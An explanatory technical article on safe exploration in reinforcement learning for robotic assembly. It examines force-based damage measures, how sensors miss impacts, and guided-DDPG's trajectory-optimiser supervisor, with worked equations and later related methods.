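# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for robot assembly: using a model-based supervisor to avoid damaging trials

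## Why can a learning robot damage parts during assembly, and how is the damage measured?

Safe exploration in reinforcement learning deals with the harm a machine can do while it is learning. In robot assembly, this harm is mostly mechanical. An arm learning by trial and error to fit a plug into a socket, or a gear onto a shaft, has to touch the parts to find out what works. Some attempts will press, jam or strike them hard enough to bend a pin, crack a housing or overload the arm's own joints. One remedy is to add a supervisor, a component that models how the robot and the parts move and uses that model to suggest, take or change actions during training.

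### Learning to put a peg in a hole

Peg insertion is the standard task in this field. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to put a round 8 mm peg into a socket with 0.5 mm of clearance, the gap between a part and the hole it must enter. The arm's estimate of the socket's position could be off by as much as 5 mm, ten times the clearance, so the arm had to feel around for the hole, which meant touching the rim, often more than once.

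The rule that the robot learns is its policy, in this case a neural network. Fifteen times a second the network takes in noisy readings of the gripper's position and speed, the contact force and the socket's estimated position, and puts out a new target for the gripper to move towards. The robot also receives a reward at each step, a number that rises as the peg nears its final place, with bonuses for centring the peg over the hole and for finishing. One attempt from start to finish is a trial (papers also say rollout or episode). Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward of a trial,

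$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

Because nobody tells the network which action was right, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. In practice, the network produces a probability distribution over actions, and the robot draws one from it at random. Many algorithms, including the one Noseworthy and colleagues used, train two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. The arm is most likely to drive a peg into a rim at the start of training, when the critic's estimates are useless and the actor's choices are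 close to random.

Nothing in the reward so far discourages force. A policy that rams the peg home scores as well as one that slides it in. Noseworthy and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

$$-\beta \max(0, \lVert F \rVert - F_{th}),$$

where $F$ is the contact force, $F_{th}$ a threshold and $\beta$ the price per newton above it. This helps, but only after the event: the network learns that 30 N is bad by producing 30 N. They could afford that because all the training took place in simulation, where a crushed socket costs nothing.

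On a real robot, a hard contact can ruin the socket and also lose training data. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a study of industrial connector assembly, points out that hard contacts end trials early, which biases the data the policy learns from. If every clumsy touch ends the attempt, the robot gets plenty of experience approaching the hole but little of what to do once it gets there, which is what it most needs to practise.

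### Why small errors become large forces

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difficulty to abrupt changes in the physics. A peg moving through the air follows one set of equations, and the equations change when it hits the rim, and again when it sticks to the surface or slides along it. A model that is accurate for free motion can therefore be badly wrong a few milliseconds later, and a mathematical proof of safety that relies on one smooth function often stops holding when the contact changes.

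They also stress that position and force are no longer separate matters once the peg touches something. Suppose the controller asks for a position slightly inside a solid surface. The arm cannot get there, so it pushes. To a first approximation,

$$\text{force} = \text{stiffness} \times \text{position error}.$$

Take an error of 1 mm. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre presses with 1 N, about the weight of a small apple. For a stiff position-controlled arm, assume 50,000 newtons per metre: the same millimetre now gives 50 N, which is plenty to damage a small connector. The 5 mm uncertainty in the peg experiment would give 5 N in one case and 250 N in the other, if nothing slipped, bent or broke first. (Something usually does. The gripper, the parts and the fixture all give a little, and the softest of them lowers the force.)

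That formula covers steady pressing but not a blow, where the arm arrives with momentum. In the textbook case of a mass $m$ striking a spring of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$, the peak force is $v\sqrt{km}$, so doubling the speed doubles the peak. With an assumed moving mass of 2 kg, the same stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 5 cm per second, the peak is about 16 N and the contact lasts roughly 20 milliseconds. In *Towards a Framework for Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation* (2021), a robot learned how approach speed affects the force of hitting a table, then picked a speed to produce a desired impact force, which it missed by about 3 N. A softer controller limits the push that follows the impact but does less to reduce the first blow, which depends largely on speed, moving mass and how hard the surfaces are.

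Parts can also jam. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) simulated inserting a peg into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. The tilt produces large sideways forces and makes the peg more likely to wedge. Pushing harder on a wedged peg raises the force without moving the peg, but a policy that has learned only that pushing works may respond by pushing harder.

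### What a supervisor can do

Supervisors use a few older control methods. One of these, trajectory optimisation, plans a whole sequence of actions in advance by minimising a cost function under a model of the robot and the parts. For a peg, the cost function might add up the remaining distance, the effort and the predicted contact force. The plan is only as good as the model. If the model places the hole 1 mm too far to the left, the optimal plan presses the peg into the rim.

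Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, takes the first action, measures the result and plans again. Because it replans often, it can correct for errors that would ruin a fixed plan. However, the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step before the next action is due.

Impedance control works at a lower level. It makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper joined the gripper to its target, so that a position error produces a limited force. The controller in the peg experiment commands

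$$F = k_p(p_{target} - p) - k_d v,$$

which is stiffness times position error, less a damping term that grows with speed. It also keeps the target within a set distance of the gripper. The hardest push it can command is that distance times the stiffness, and Noseworthy and colleagues varied this ceiling between 6.4 and 20 N during training.

With such tools a supervisor can fill three roles, and they protect the parts to very different degrees.

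The supervisor can advise the learner while the robot carries out the learner's own actions. The supervisor works out what it would have done, and training moves the policy towards that suggestion as well as towards higher reward. If the advice is given less weight as training goes on, the supervisor is called a semi-supervisor. Because advice doesn't block bad actions, it reduces hard contacts only by making the policy competent sooner.

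A model-based supervisor can act in the learner's place. A planner drives the arm during training, and the policy learns to reproduce what the planner did. The untrained policy's mistakes therefore can't damage the parts, but the planner's can, and the policy gains no experience of situations the planner never gets into.

A supervisor can also correct the learner's actions, as a safety filter does. The filter checks each proposed action against a model, passes it if the predicted result is acceptable, and otherwise changes or replaces it. For example, if the policy asks for a target 3 mm below a hard surface and the stiffness is 5,000 newtons per metre, the force would be 15 N. With a limit of 10 N, the filter could raise the target to 2 mm below the surface and leave the rest of the action unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also describe a more drastic variant, model predictive shielding, which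 forecasts a violation and substitutes a recovery action. They note that force limits are harder to filter than position limits because force depends on the state of the contact and how the motion is changing, as well as on the arm's position.

### What counts as damage

"Safety" has several meanings in this literature. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list bounds on force and energy, controller stability, staying within a set of permitted states, a limit on the probability of failure, and the protection and comfort of people nearby. For parts on a workbench, the bounds on force matter most. The survey's practical version of these bounds is a force envelope over time, which limits the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force multiplied by duration), with tighter limits near fragile surfaces.

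Peak force is the simplest measure: the largest contact force in a trial. It suits brittle parts, which fail at a threshold. It says nothing about duration, so many authors also look at force in excess of a force limit $F_{max}$, the largest contact force that the task allows. Added up over a trial, the accumulated excess is

$$A = \sum_t \max(0, F_t - F_{max})\,\Delta t,$$

with $\Delta t$ the time between readings. Neither number can stand in for the other. Pressing 1 N over the limit for a full second and striking 50 N over it for 20 milliseconds both give an excess of 1 newton-second, and only one of them is likely to crack a plastic housing.

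*QBIT* (Schempp, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for insertion quality, uses a related quantity called force energy, which is the average of the squared force over the whole insertion. Squaring gives large forces extra weight, but an average can still obscure a brief spike. For example, if a robot presses steadily at 5 N for ten seconds, with one 20-millisecond spike to 80 N, the spike raises the root-mean-square force from 5 N to about 6.1 N. The benchmark also measures smoothness as the standard deviation of the force's rate of change, which responds much more strongly to such a spike.

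Counts of broken parts and emergency stops are the simplest and crudest measures of damage. A broken part is direct evidence of harm, but breakages are rare enough that a short experiment may produce none, and hairline cracks or worn contacts may not show. The number of emergency stops depends on where someone set the trigger. Both counts hardly apply in simulation, since the usual simulators treat parts as rigid bodies that never break. He and Deng, for instance, ended a simulated trial if the force reached 75 N, but only to rule out absurd states, and they did not count that cut-off as enforcing the force limit. Some failures fall between a broken part and an emergency stop. When Noseworthy and colleagues removed the force penalty from training, the nut in their threading task always slipped out of the gripper, and they had no results to report for that version.

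The safe success rate is the share of trials that finish the task without ever exceeding the force limit. He and Deng use a strict form of it, in which the peg must reach full depth and the force along the hole's axis must stay within the limit at every simulation step (120 per second). Their limit does not cover sideways force. A tilted hole produces a lot of it, so a trial can pass their test with a heavy side load.

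### Success can hide the blows

He and Deng's results show how much the choice of measure matters. Their policy completed 96.5% of insertions but only 85.8% within the force limit, so about one in nine completed insertions exceeded it. A fixed-gain controller completed 69.7% and stayed within the limit in 50.1%. Average peak force is a poor guide to this difference, because it was 6.7 N for the learned policy and 7.1 N for the fixed-gain controller. The comparison used three force limits within the training range of 6.5 to 9 N, close enough to these averages that a small shift in force could change whether many trials stayed within the limit.

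The gap between insertions and safe insertions widens as the force limit tightens, and counting only insertions would reveal almost none of the decline in safety. At 6.5 N, the strictest limit in training, the policy's safe success rate was 36.9%, compared with 3.1% for a version that did not receive the limit as an input. Both still got the peg into the hole. At 5.5 N, the policy's safe success rate was zero, although most trials still ended with a full insertion.

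A safe success rate should be reported with its force limit. He and Deng observe that raising the limit improves a policy's score even when its behavior stays the same. In their main comparison, a policy that never received the force limit scored 89.3%, slightly above the one that did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

On real robots, too, methods that can complete the same task differ in how much force they apply. Schempp and colleagues ran three insertion methods on a physical arm, 100 times each, from starting positions where all three could succeed. They scored each method relative to the best result, with higher scores being better. On sideways force energy, a force-controlled method scored 0.9999, a learned method 0.75 and plain position control 0.0002. In the peg experiment of Noseworthy and colleagues, a policy with force readings succeeded in 84% of real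 trials and one without them in 82%, a difference well within the noise, but the mean force was 5.5 N with the readings and 7.1 N without. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude that task success is not evidence of safety, because a robot can succeed while still behaving unsafely.

### What the sensor misses

All these figures are valid only if the sensor registered the force. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) estimates that a brief collision between slightly soft surfaces lasts 20 to 30 milliseconds. A sensor that takes 30 readings a second has 33 milliseconds between readings, so it can miss the whole collision. At 200 readings a second, it would take four to six readings during the collision. Impacts between harder parts are shorter and need even faster sensors.

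The lost readings can affect how well the robot learns as well as how well it can be evaluated. In *ManipForce*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling rate of a wrist sensor between 30 and 200 readings a second on a real robot. They found that high-frequency force data improved the policy, especially in tasks that demand precision and stable contact. They argue that thinning the force signal to match a camera's frame rate loses detail about how the contact develops. Their robot learned from human demonstrations rather than trial and error, but a trial-and-error learner would find it no easier to avoid a jam that the sensor misses.

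Filtering has a similar effect. Raw force signals are noisy, so researchers smooth them. *InsertAnything* (2026) subtracts a baseline from each fingertip reading and then applies an exponential moving average, which blends each new reading with the running value. With an illustrative weight of 0.2 on the new reading, a 50 N spike that lasts for one reading comes out as a 10 N bump. The smoothed signal may be a sensible input for a policy, but it understates the peak force on the part by a factor of five.

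Force readings can also be higher than the actual contact force. Many arms have no force sensor at the wrist and estimate contact force from joint measurements. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) found a false peak in such estimates at the moment of collision, because the estimator could not keep up with the sudden change. The tool's weight can also register as contact force. When Lee and colleagues tilted their sensing device on its side, the tool's weight raised the uncorrected force reading to 8 N, more than He and Deng's strictest limit. After correction, the reading stayed within 1 N.

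Simulated forces avoid the sensor problem, but they can be very sensitive to small changes in the model. In one of Schempp and colleagues' contact models, shrinking the simulated part to 98.9% of its size instead of 99% had a huge effect on the maximum force. A simulated peak force is therefore somewhat doubtful unless someone has compared it with a real one.

### Damage in training and damage afterwards

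Zhang and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which reduces unsafe actions during learning, from safe execution, which keeps a policy within its limits once it is in use. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a policy may end up gentle after thousands of violent trials, or a filter may keep every training trial within limits but leave a policy that becomes rough once the filter is removed. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe the two types of safety as learning before contact and learning during contact, but that is a different division and less useful for assembly, where the robot cannot learn much before it touches something.

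He and Deng measured all their percentages on finished policies, which they froze before testing, so the final safe success rate leaves out any damage done during training. According to their published settings, they trained on 512 simulated robots for 600 rounds, with 128 steps per robot per round at 60 steps a second. That is about 180 hours of insertion. No trial lasts longer than 25 seconds, so the policy made at least 26,000 attempts. On real hardware, one damaging blow in every thousand attempts would have meant at least 26 damaged parts, and the rate would surely be higher early in training.

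In a gear-assembly experiment, *PPO-EAL* (2026) plots violations during training and tabulates violation rates beside reward and success. Its limits cover joint position, speed and torque but not contact force, so an arm can stay well within its torque limits and still crush the part it is holding. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Zhang (2026), warns that joint limits can miss excessive pressure at the tool.

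### No common test

Zhang and colleagues recommend that every study report task success, the number and severity of violations, efficiency, variation between training runs, and, where applicable, physical quantities such as peak force. They prefer listing the numbers of successful and violating trials side by side to using a single combined score, which can be the same for an overly cautious policy and one that uses excessive force.

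Few studies yet allow a direct comparison. The survey found no benchmark that tests the different approaches to safety on the same contact-rich task under matched conditions, so its ranking of methods relies on judgement. Two of its authors scored each family of methods from 1 to 5 on qualities such as strength of guarantee and data efficiency, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Safety benchmarks are few and mostly abstract, and they lack a standard way to evaluate contact force. Kim and colleagues, whose review covers work up to April 2026, also report a shortage of safety benchmarks for manipulation. The benchmark by Schempp and colleagues comes closest for insertion, but it evaluates finished methods and does not record what happens to the parts during training. Comparing a violation rate from one study with a peak force from another does not show which supervisor protects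 parts better, even when both studies put a peg in a hole.

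## How does a trajectory optimiser act as a semi-supervisor, and what did it achieve?

The main example of a semi-supervisor in assembly is guided-DDPG, which Fan, Luo and Tomizuka described in *A Learning Framework for High Precision Industrial Assembly* (2018). It combines guided policy search, in which a trajectory optimiser trains a network, with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm that uses no model of the robot or the parts.

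### Guided policy search

Training a large network by trial and error takes many trials. Guided policy search instead uses an optimiser to find out how to do the task from a few fixed starting positions, then trains the network to copy the optimiser. This second step is ordinary supervised learning, which needs far less data. Montgomery (2016) calls the optimiser a "teacher" in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*.

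In *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015) used the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot with fairly soft joints. The robot learned to stack tight-fitting Lego blocks, thread wooden rings onto pegs and put the wheels on a toy aeroplane.

1. The robot runs a simple controller a few times and records what happens. For every time step $t$, the controller has its own rule, $u_t = K_t x_t + k_t + \text{noise}$, where $x_t$ is the state of the robot and $u_t$ the torques on its joints. The noise provides the exploration.
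2. The algorithm fits a linear model to the recordings, again one for every time step: $x_{t+1} \approx A_t x_t + B_t u_t + c_t$. Nobody has to write down the friction of the peg or the springiness of the block.
3. The optimiser computes a better controller under that model. With linear dynamics and a locally quadratic cost, it can do this exactly, working backwards from the last time step.
4. The network trains on the controller's states and actions until it reproduces them.

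The model in step 2 holds only near the trajectories that produced it, so the optimiser may not move far in one round. It solves

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \ell(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the cost, $\hat p$ the old distribution of trajectories, $p$ the new one, and $D_{KL}$ a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The permitted distance $\epsilon$ defines the trust region.

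In step 4, a network that copies the teacher slightly wrongly drifts into states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to copy. Guided policy search therefore also adjusts the teacher, adding a penalty that pulls the optimised trajectories towards what the network can reproduce. According to *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), comparable imitation methods typically leave out this adjustment.

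The robot learned a successful controller for each task in 20 to 25 trials, which took about ten minutes, including three or four minutes of movement. The trained network placed the Lego block in 17 of 20 attempts at the positions used in training and in all 25 attempts at new positions between them. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) reports that guided policy search needs more trials than methods that learn a full model and plan with it, but fewer than methods that adjust the policy directly.

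The network never drove the PR2 during training. Only the simple controllers did.

### Why stiff arms and force readings spoil the fit

The whole scheme depends on step 2, but a straight line describes contact poorly. Suppose the stiff arm from the earlier example, at 50,000 newtons per metre, runs five trials. At the same time step in each, the peg's target is 0.2 mm above the rim, 0.1 mm above it, level with it, 0.1 mm below and 0.2 mm below. The contact forces are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10 N. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 25 N per millimetre, half the true stiffness. Half a millimetre below the rim, it predicts 15.5 N, but the arm would press with 25 N. If all five trials had stayed above the rim, the line would have been flat and the model would have predicted no force at any depth.

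An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre produces the same proportional error, but that error is only 0.2 N instead of 9.5 N. Fan and colleagues make roughly this point about earlier work, in which researchers usually ran guided policy search on soft robots, such as the PR2, and left force out of the state. On a rigid arm with force feedback, a slight change in the trajectory changes the dynamics drastically, and the method doesn't converge consistently.

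This slows learning partly by shrinking the optimiser's steps. Levine and colleagues set the trust region by comparing the improvement the model predicted with the improvement the robot achieved. They assume that a step of size $\epsilon$ changes the cost by $b\epsilon + a\epsilon^2$, where $b$ is negative (the predicted gain) and $a$ measures the added cost from dynamics the model missed. The best step is then $\epsilon = -b/2a$. If contact makes $a$ four times as large, the optimiser may move only a quarter as far per round.

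*Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (2016) replaced the model-based teacher with one that learns from sampled trials without a model. This was meant to handle tasks whose dynamics change abruptly, such as opening a door.

### Two assembly studies

A trajectory optimiser can also fail when its model is good, because it improves a trajectory in small steps and can get stuck on a poor one. Thomas, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robotic Assembly from CAD*, give the example of a ring lying on the floor beside the peg it should go onto. If the cost is the distance to the goal, the optimiser soon reduces it by sliding the ring sideways until it touches the peg. It is unlikely to discover that it should lift the ring over the top, because lifting would increase the distance before reducing it. The robot ends up pushing the ring against the side of the peg.

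A motion planner, which considers only geometry, used the parts' design files to find a collision-free path from start to goal. The cost function then measured the distance to a point moving along this path. The point stayed at the goal long enough at the end to make reaching it worthwhile. The first round of training used an ordinary controller that tracked the path, instead of the uninformed controller that the usual algorithm starts with.

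The experiments covered three tasks on a PR2 robot, each from an easy and a hard starting position, with gaps of 1 mm or less between the 3D-printed parts. With the planned path, the robot succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. With the same optimiser but the plain distance cost, it succeeded in 5 of 30, all with the peg starting directly above its hole. A standard controller that followed the planned path without learning succeeded once. Learning took 25 to 150 trials and averaged about half an hour of robot time per task.

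The path-following controller's failure could cause damage. When the ring arrives slightly to one side of the peg, the controller keeps following the plan and presses the ring against the top of the peg. The learned controller corrected the misalignment, but it used only positions and velocities, and Thomas and colleagues did not measure how hard either controller pressed.

In *Reinforcement Learning on Variable Impedance Controller for High-Precision Robotic Assembly*, Luo, Solowjow and colleagues (2019) gave a Sawyer arm the task of assembling a gear set in four steps, one of which required an accuracy better than 0.1 mm. Their optimiser chooses the wrench (force and torque) at the tool instead of the usual seven joint torques, and a conventional controller converts the wrench into joint torques. A weak position controller runs alongside, because an arm told to push with 5 N in empty space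 would otherwise keep accelerating.

With this change, the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts across the four steps, compared with 1 of 20 for the joint-torque version. That single success was attributed to lucky noise. With the change, the robot usually learned to succeed after three rounds of four trials.

Luo and colleagues then added the force readings to the state, but the total stayed at 16 of 20, even though people do this task largely by feel. Their explanation is that force readings are not Markovian, meaning that the present reading and action don't determine the next reading, even approximately, so a model fitted to them predicts little. For example, a peg pressing at 5 N may be about to slip into the hole or about to wedge.

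Feeding force readings into the network's first layer together with the joint positions did even more harm. That network often failed to copy its teacher at all, moved randomly in free space and succeeded in 0 of 30 tests. When the readings entered just before the output instead, the network succeeded in 23 of 30 tests with the base moved by 1 to 5 cm, only slightly better than its teacher's 19.

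### Guided-DDPG step by step

Fan and colleagues wanted both a stiff arm and force feedback. In guided policy search, the network learns from the optimiser and can't outperform it. Their method, guided-DDPG, keeps the optimiser but adds a critic that learns from the robot's own trials and gradually takes over training the network.

The algorithm keeps two replay buffers, which are stores of past time steps that it samples for training. Buffer $R_1$ holds up to 2,000 steps of the optimiser's finished trajectories. Buffer $R_2$ holds up to a million steps from everything the robot has done. Each round of training proceeds like this:

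1. The robot runs the current actor, and the results go into $R_2$.
2. The optimiser fits local linear dynamics to these trials and improves the trajectory within a trust region around the actor's behavior. It does this three times, and after the first pass it measures the trust region from its own previous trajectory.
3. The robot runs the final trajectory. The results go into both buffers.
4. The learner takes over and runs its own trials, with random noise added to each action. After every time step, the algorithm draws 64 steps from each buffer and updates both networks.

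The learner gets 21 trials of its own in the first round, and this number rises by 15 each round, so the optimiser steps in less and less often.

The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in R_2}\big(y_j - Q(s_j,a_j)\big)^2 \;+\; w\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R_1}\big(Q(s_i,a_i) - Q_i^{to}\big)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is standard DDPG. Its target, $y_j = r_j + \gamma Q'(s_{j+1}, u'(s_{j+1}))$, is the reward received plus the discounted estimate of future value, where $Q'$ and $u'$ are slowly updated copies of the critic and the actor. This target is nearly useless at the start of training because neither the critic nor the actor has been trained. The right-hand sum gives the critic a better target, the value $Q_i^{to}$ that the optimiser computed from its fitted model.

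The actor, written $u(s)$, should choose actions that the critic rates highly while staying close to the optimiser's actions $a_i$. Fan and colleagues print its objective as

$$\max_{u}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in R_2} Q(s_j,u(s_j)) \;+\; w\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R_1}\lVert u(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2 .$$

The plus sign before the squared distance from the supervisor's action must be a minus. The formula is maximised, so as printed it rewards the actor for getting as far from the supervisor's advice as possible. This is probably a misprint, since an actor trained that way is unlikely to have produced the results below, but it would mislead anyone who implements the formula as printed.

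A one-dimensional case shows how the corrected version behaves. Suppose the critic's rating is $-(u-u^*)^2$, which is highest at the action $u^*$, and the supervisor recommends $a$. Maximising $-(u-u^*)^2 - w(u-a)^2$ gives

$$u = \frac{u^* + w\,a}{1+w}.$$

At $w=1$, the actor's action is halfway between the action the critic rates highest and the supervisor's action. At $w=0.1$, it is about 9% of the way from the critic's action to the supervisor's. With the printed sign and $w=1$, the squared terms cancel and there is no best action, because the objective keeps improving as the action moves further from the supervisor's.

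The weight fades according to

$$w = \frac{c}{c+N},$$

where $N$ counts the learner's trials so far and the constant $c$ sets the speed. It starts at 1, whatever $c$ is.

| Learner's trials, $N$ | $c=1$ | $c=10$ | $c=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With $c=1$, the weight has dropped to about 5% by the time the optimiser runs again at the start of the second round. Most of the direct guidance therefore comes from a single set of trajectories, fitted to the behavior of an untrained actor. The weight multiplies quantities in different units, so 5% does not mean 5% of the influence. The schedule depends only on the number of trials, so the weight keeps falling even if the learner still performs badly after a hundred attempts.

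### What the simulations found

The comparison used a simulated UR5, a common industrial arm, in two tasks with 0.1 mm of clearance: pressing a Lego brick into place and joining two U-shaped parts. The policy received the tool's pose and the wrench (force and torque) and produced joint torques.

Fan and colleagues report that guided-DDPG needed 1,500 trials and 37.3 minutes, while plain DDPG needed 7,000 trials and 83 minutes. Guidance cut the number of trials by more than three quarters but the time by just over half, because the optimiser's computation raised the average trial from about 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. The saving in trials would matter more on a real robot, where resetting the parts may take longer than the computing.

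The gap was somewhat wider in the learning curves for the Lego task. Guided-DDPG first crossed the threshold for success at 800 trials and succeeded consistently after 2,000. Plain DDPG first crossed it at 5,000, but its performance collapsed at around 10,000 and varied widely over seven runs. Two newer algorithms without a supervisor, TD3 and SAC, learned about as slowly as plain DDPG, although Fan and colleagues mostly left their settings at the defaults.

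The ablation, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, is more surprising. From best to worst, the order was:

1. guidance for both actor and critic
2. plain DDPG with the optimiser's trajectories added to its buffer
3. plain DDPG
4. guidance for the critic only
5. guidance for the actor only

Guiding only the actor or only the critic worked worse than guiding neither. Fan and colleagues attribute this to each network passing its errors to the other. When only the actor was guided, they describe its early exploration as safe, but the critic was learning from poor targets. Once the supervisor's weight dropped, the actor had to follow a critic that had not learned to evaluate actions well. When only the critic was guided, its other targets still came from the actor's poor behavior, and the actor learned from that critic. The actor-only result is the more worrying for safety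 because that version explored safely at first but performed worst in the end.

The second-best variant adds no terms to either objective and only gives the learner some good trajectories. Some of the benefit of guided-DDPG may therefore come from better data, regardless of the weight $w$.

Keeping the supervisor on for longer did not help. Values of $c$ between 1 and 10 gave similar results, but $c=100$ made learning unstable. A large weight keeps pulling the actor back to the optimiser's trajectories, which are a useful starting point but not good enough to settle on, for the reasons given earlier about stiff contact.

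The trained policy also handled changes it had not seen in training. It found the hole when Fan and colleagues moved it by up to 5 mm, fitted bricks of other shapes, and worked with clearances of 10 micrometres, 1 micrometre and zero. The zero-clearance result reflects the simulator more than the policy, because real parts with no clearance need force to fit together, and small errors in their shape would determine how much.

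### On a real arm

In the hardware test, a UR5 held a Lego brick on a 3D-printed stick, with a force sensor at the wrist. The clearance was below 0.2 mm, and the hole's position was uncertain by 0.5 mm. The policy chose tool velocities, which a lower-level controller followed, so this was a different and gentler problem than choosing joint torques. Both learners were also limited in how far from the hole they could explore.

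Plain DDPG took 2 hours to find a working policy with exploration limited to 1 mm around the hole. Guided-DDPG took 1.5 hours with a limit of 3 mm. If the limit applied in all three directions, Guided-DDPG had 27 times the volume to search, so its advantage was larger than the half-hour difference suggests.

The test is still weak evidence, because Fan and colleagues give only one time for each method, with no spread, and plain DDPG had varied a great deal between runs in simulation. The two learners also had different limits, so the test can't show how long either would have needed under the other's limits. Fan and colleagues also don't report how many of the real trials failed, or how they failed.

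### Was the exploration safer?

Fan and colleagues say that their framework constrains exploration to a safe, narrow space. The space is plausibly narrow, but its safety is an inference from that, because they report no contact forces during training and no count of damaged parts or emergency stops, in simulation or on the arm. At least the force data existed, since the policy read the force sensor at every step.

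Nor does the supervisor try to limit force. Its cost function is

$$\ell(s,a) = 0.0001\,\lVert a\rVert + \lVert \text{tool position} - \text{target}\rVert .$$

The optimiser's state includes the force readings, but no term in the cost directly penalises large forces. The closest is a small penalty on actions. If the units are metres and newton-metres, moving the brick 1 mm closer can offset the penalty on up to 10 newton-metres of additional joint torque, or 20 N at the end of a half-metre lever. The penalty only weakly discourages pushing that gains nothing, as when the brick has wedged. On the real arm, where the actions were velocities, the same term would not have penalised force at all.

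Guided-DDPG runs the learner on the robot from the start, whereas guided policy search keeps the network off the robot until it has learned. Even the trials that the optimiser uses for its first fit come from the untrained actor, and 21 trials with added noise follow in the same round. The optimiser influences the actor only through gradual updates to the actor's weights, and no safety filter checks an action before the arm carries it out.

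A narrower search isn't necessarily gentler, because contacts in insertion happen close to the hole. A learner that goes straight to the rim will touch it in every trial, so it can do more harm than one that wanders in free air. Guided-DDPG used between a fifth and a quarter as many trials as plain DDPG, so it would damage fewer parts if the risk per trial were the same. That advantage would disappear if guidance made a damaging contact about 4.7 times as likely in each trial. Early competence probably lowers the risk per trial, but Fan and colleagues' results can't confirm it.

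The hardware test does not help here, because its strongest protection was the hand-set limit on exploration, and the guided learner had the looser limit. If the limit applied to the commanded position, the stiff arm assumed earlier would press with up to 150 N when commanded 3 mm into a surface, three times the force at 1 mm.

The experiments support the claim that an imperfect optimiser, faded out quickly, reduced the number of trials needed to learn a tight insertion in simulation. Needing fewer trials is useful for safety because every trial carries some risk.

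### What later work kept

Assembly researchers mostly kept the actor-critic learner and dropped the optimiser. *Dynamic Experience Replay* (2020) cites guided-DDPG as a combination of model-free and model-based learning, but builds on a version of DDPG that keeps human demonstrations permanently in the replay buffer, much like the second-best variant in the ablation. It avoids modelling the robot's dynamics because simulators usually model them inaccurately. Jieliang Luo, a co-author of guided-DDPG, also moved away from the optimiser. In *A Learning Approach to Robot-Agnostic Force-Guided High Precision Assembly* (2020), Luo and Li trained a distributed relative of DDPG on force and torque alone, in a simulation without a robot arm, and the resulting policies worked on three different simulated arms.

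*Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021) used a human operator instead of a trajectory optimiser to advise the robot on real hardware. The operator supplied demonstrations and corrected the robot while it was learning. The method also omitted the random noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions, because the demonstrations and the randomness of training provided enough exploration. Omitting the noise removes one source of hard contacts that remained in guided-DDPG.

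Lian, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances*, used human guidance for a cylinder 170 mm across with 0.1 mm of clearance, a part heavy enough for a wrong move to do real damage. People guided the robot through the assembly by hand, and a network trained to imitate them became the starting point for the actor. All the trial and error took place in simulation, where a geometric check cancelled actions leading to a collision. The learner succeeded within 500 trials, while algorithms without the demonstrations needed more than 1,000. The method also differed from those algorithms by splitting the task into turning and sliding, and a version without that split struggled to succeed at all.

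The fading weight has survived too, in a form that would do more to protect the parts. *UniBYD* (2025), a method for training robot hands in simulation, applies the weight to the action itself. The hand carries out

$$a = (1-\beta)\,a_{policy} + \beta\,a_{expert},$$

where $\beta$ starts near 1 and falls steadily to 0. The untrained policy has almost no say in what the hand does at first. Guided-DDPG's weight has no such effect, because it changes what the actor learns and leaves the executed action alone. The expert in this case is a recorded demonstration, which can't respond if the object has moved. *ATG-MoE* (2026) describes an assembly method by Xu and colleagues on similar lines, which combines the actor's output with that of a conventional force controller and so reduces the risk from random exploration on a real robot.

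Trajectory optimisers have had more success outside assembly. In *CACTO* (Grandesso, Alboni and colleagues, 2022), the optimiser trains the critic, the critic trains the actor, and the actor gives the optimiser a better starting point, which helps it avoid getting stuck as Thomas and colleagues' ring did. Guiding only the critic failed in guided-DDPG but works here, probably because the critic learns only from optimised trajectories, not from the actor's poor trials. *CACTO-SL* (Alboni, Grandesso and colleagues, 2023) also trained the critic on how the optimiser's values change from one state to the next, which cut the number of optimised trajectories by a factor of 3 to 10.

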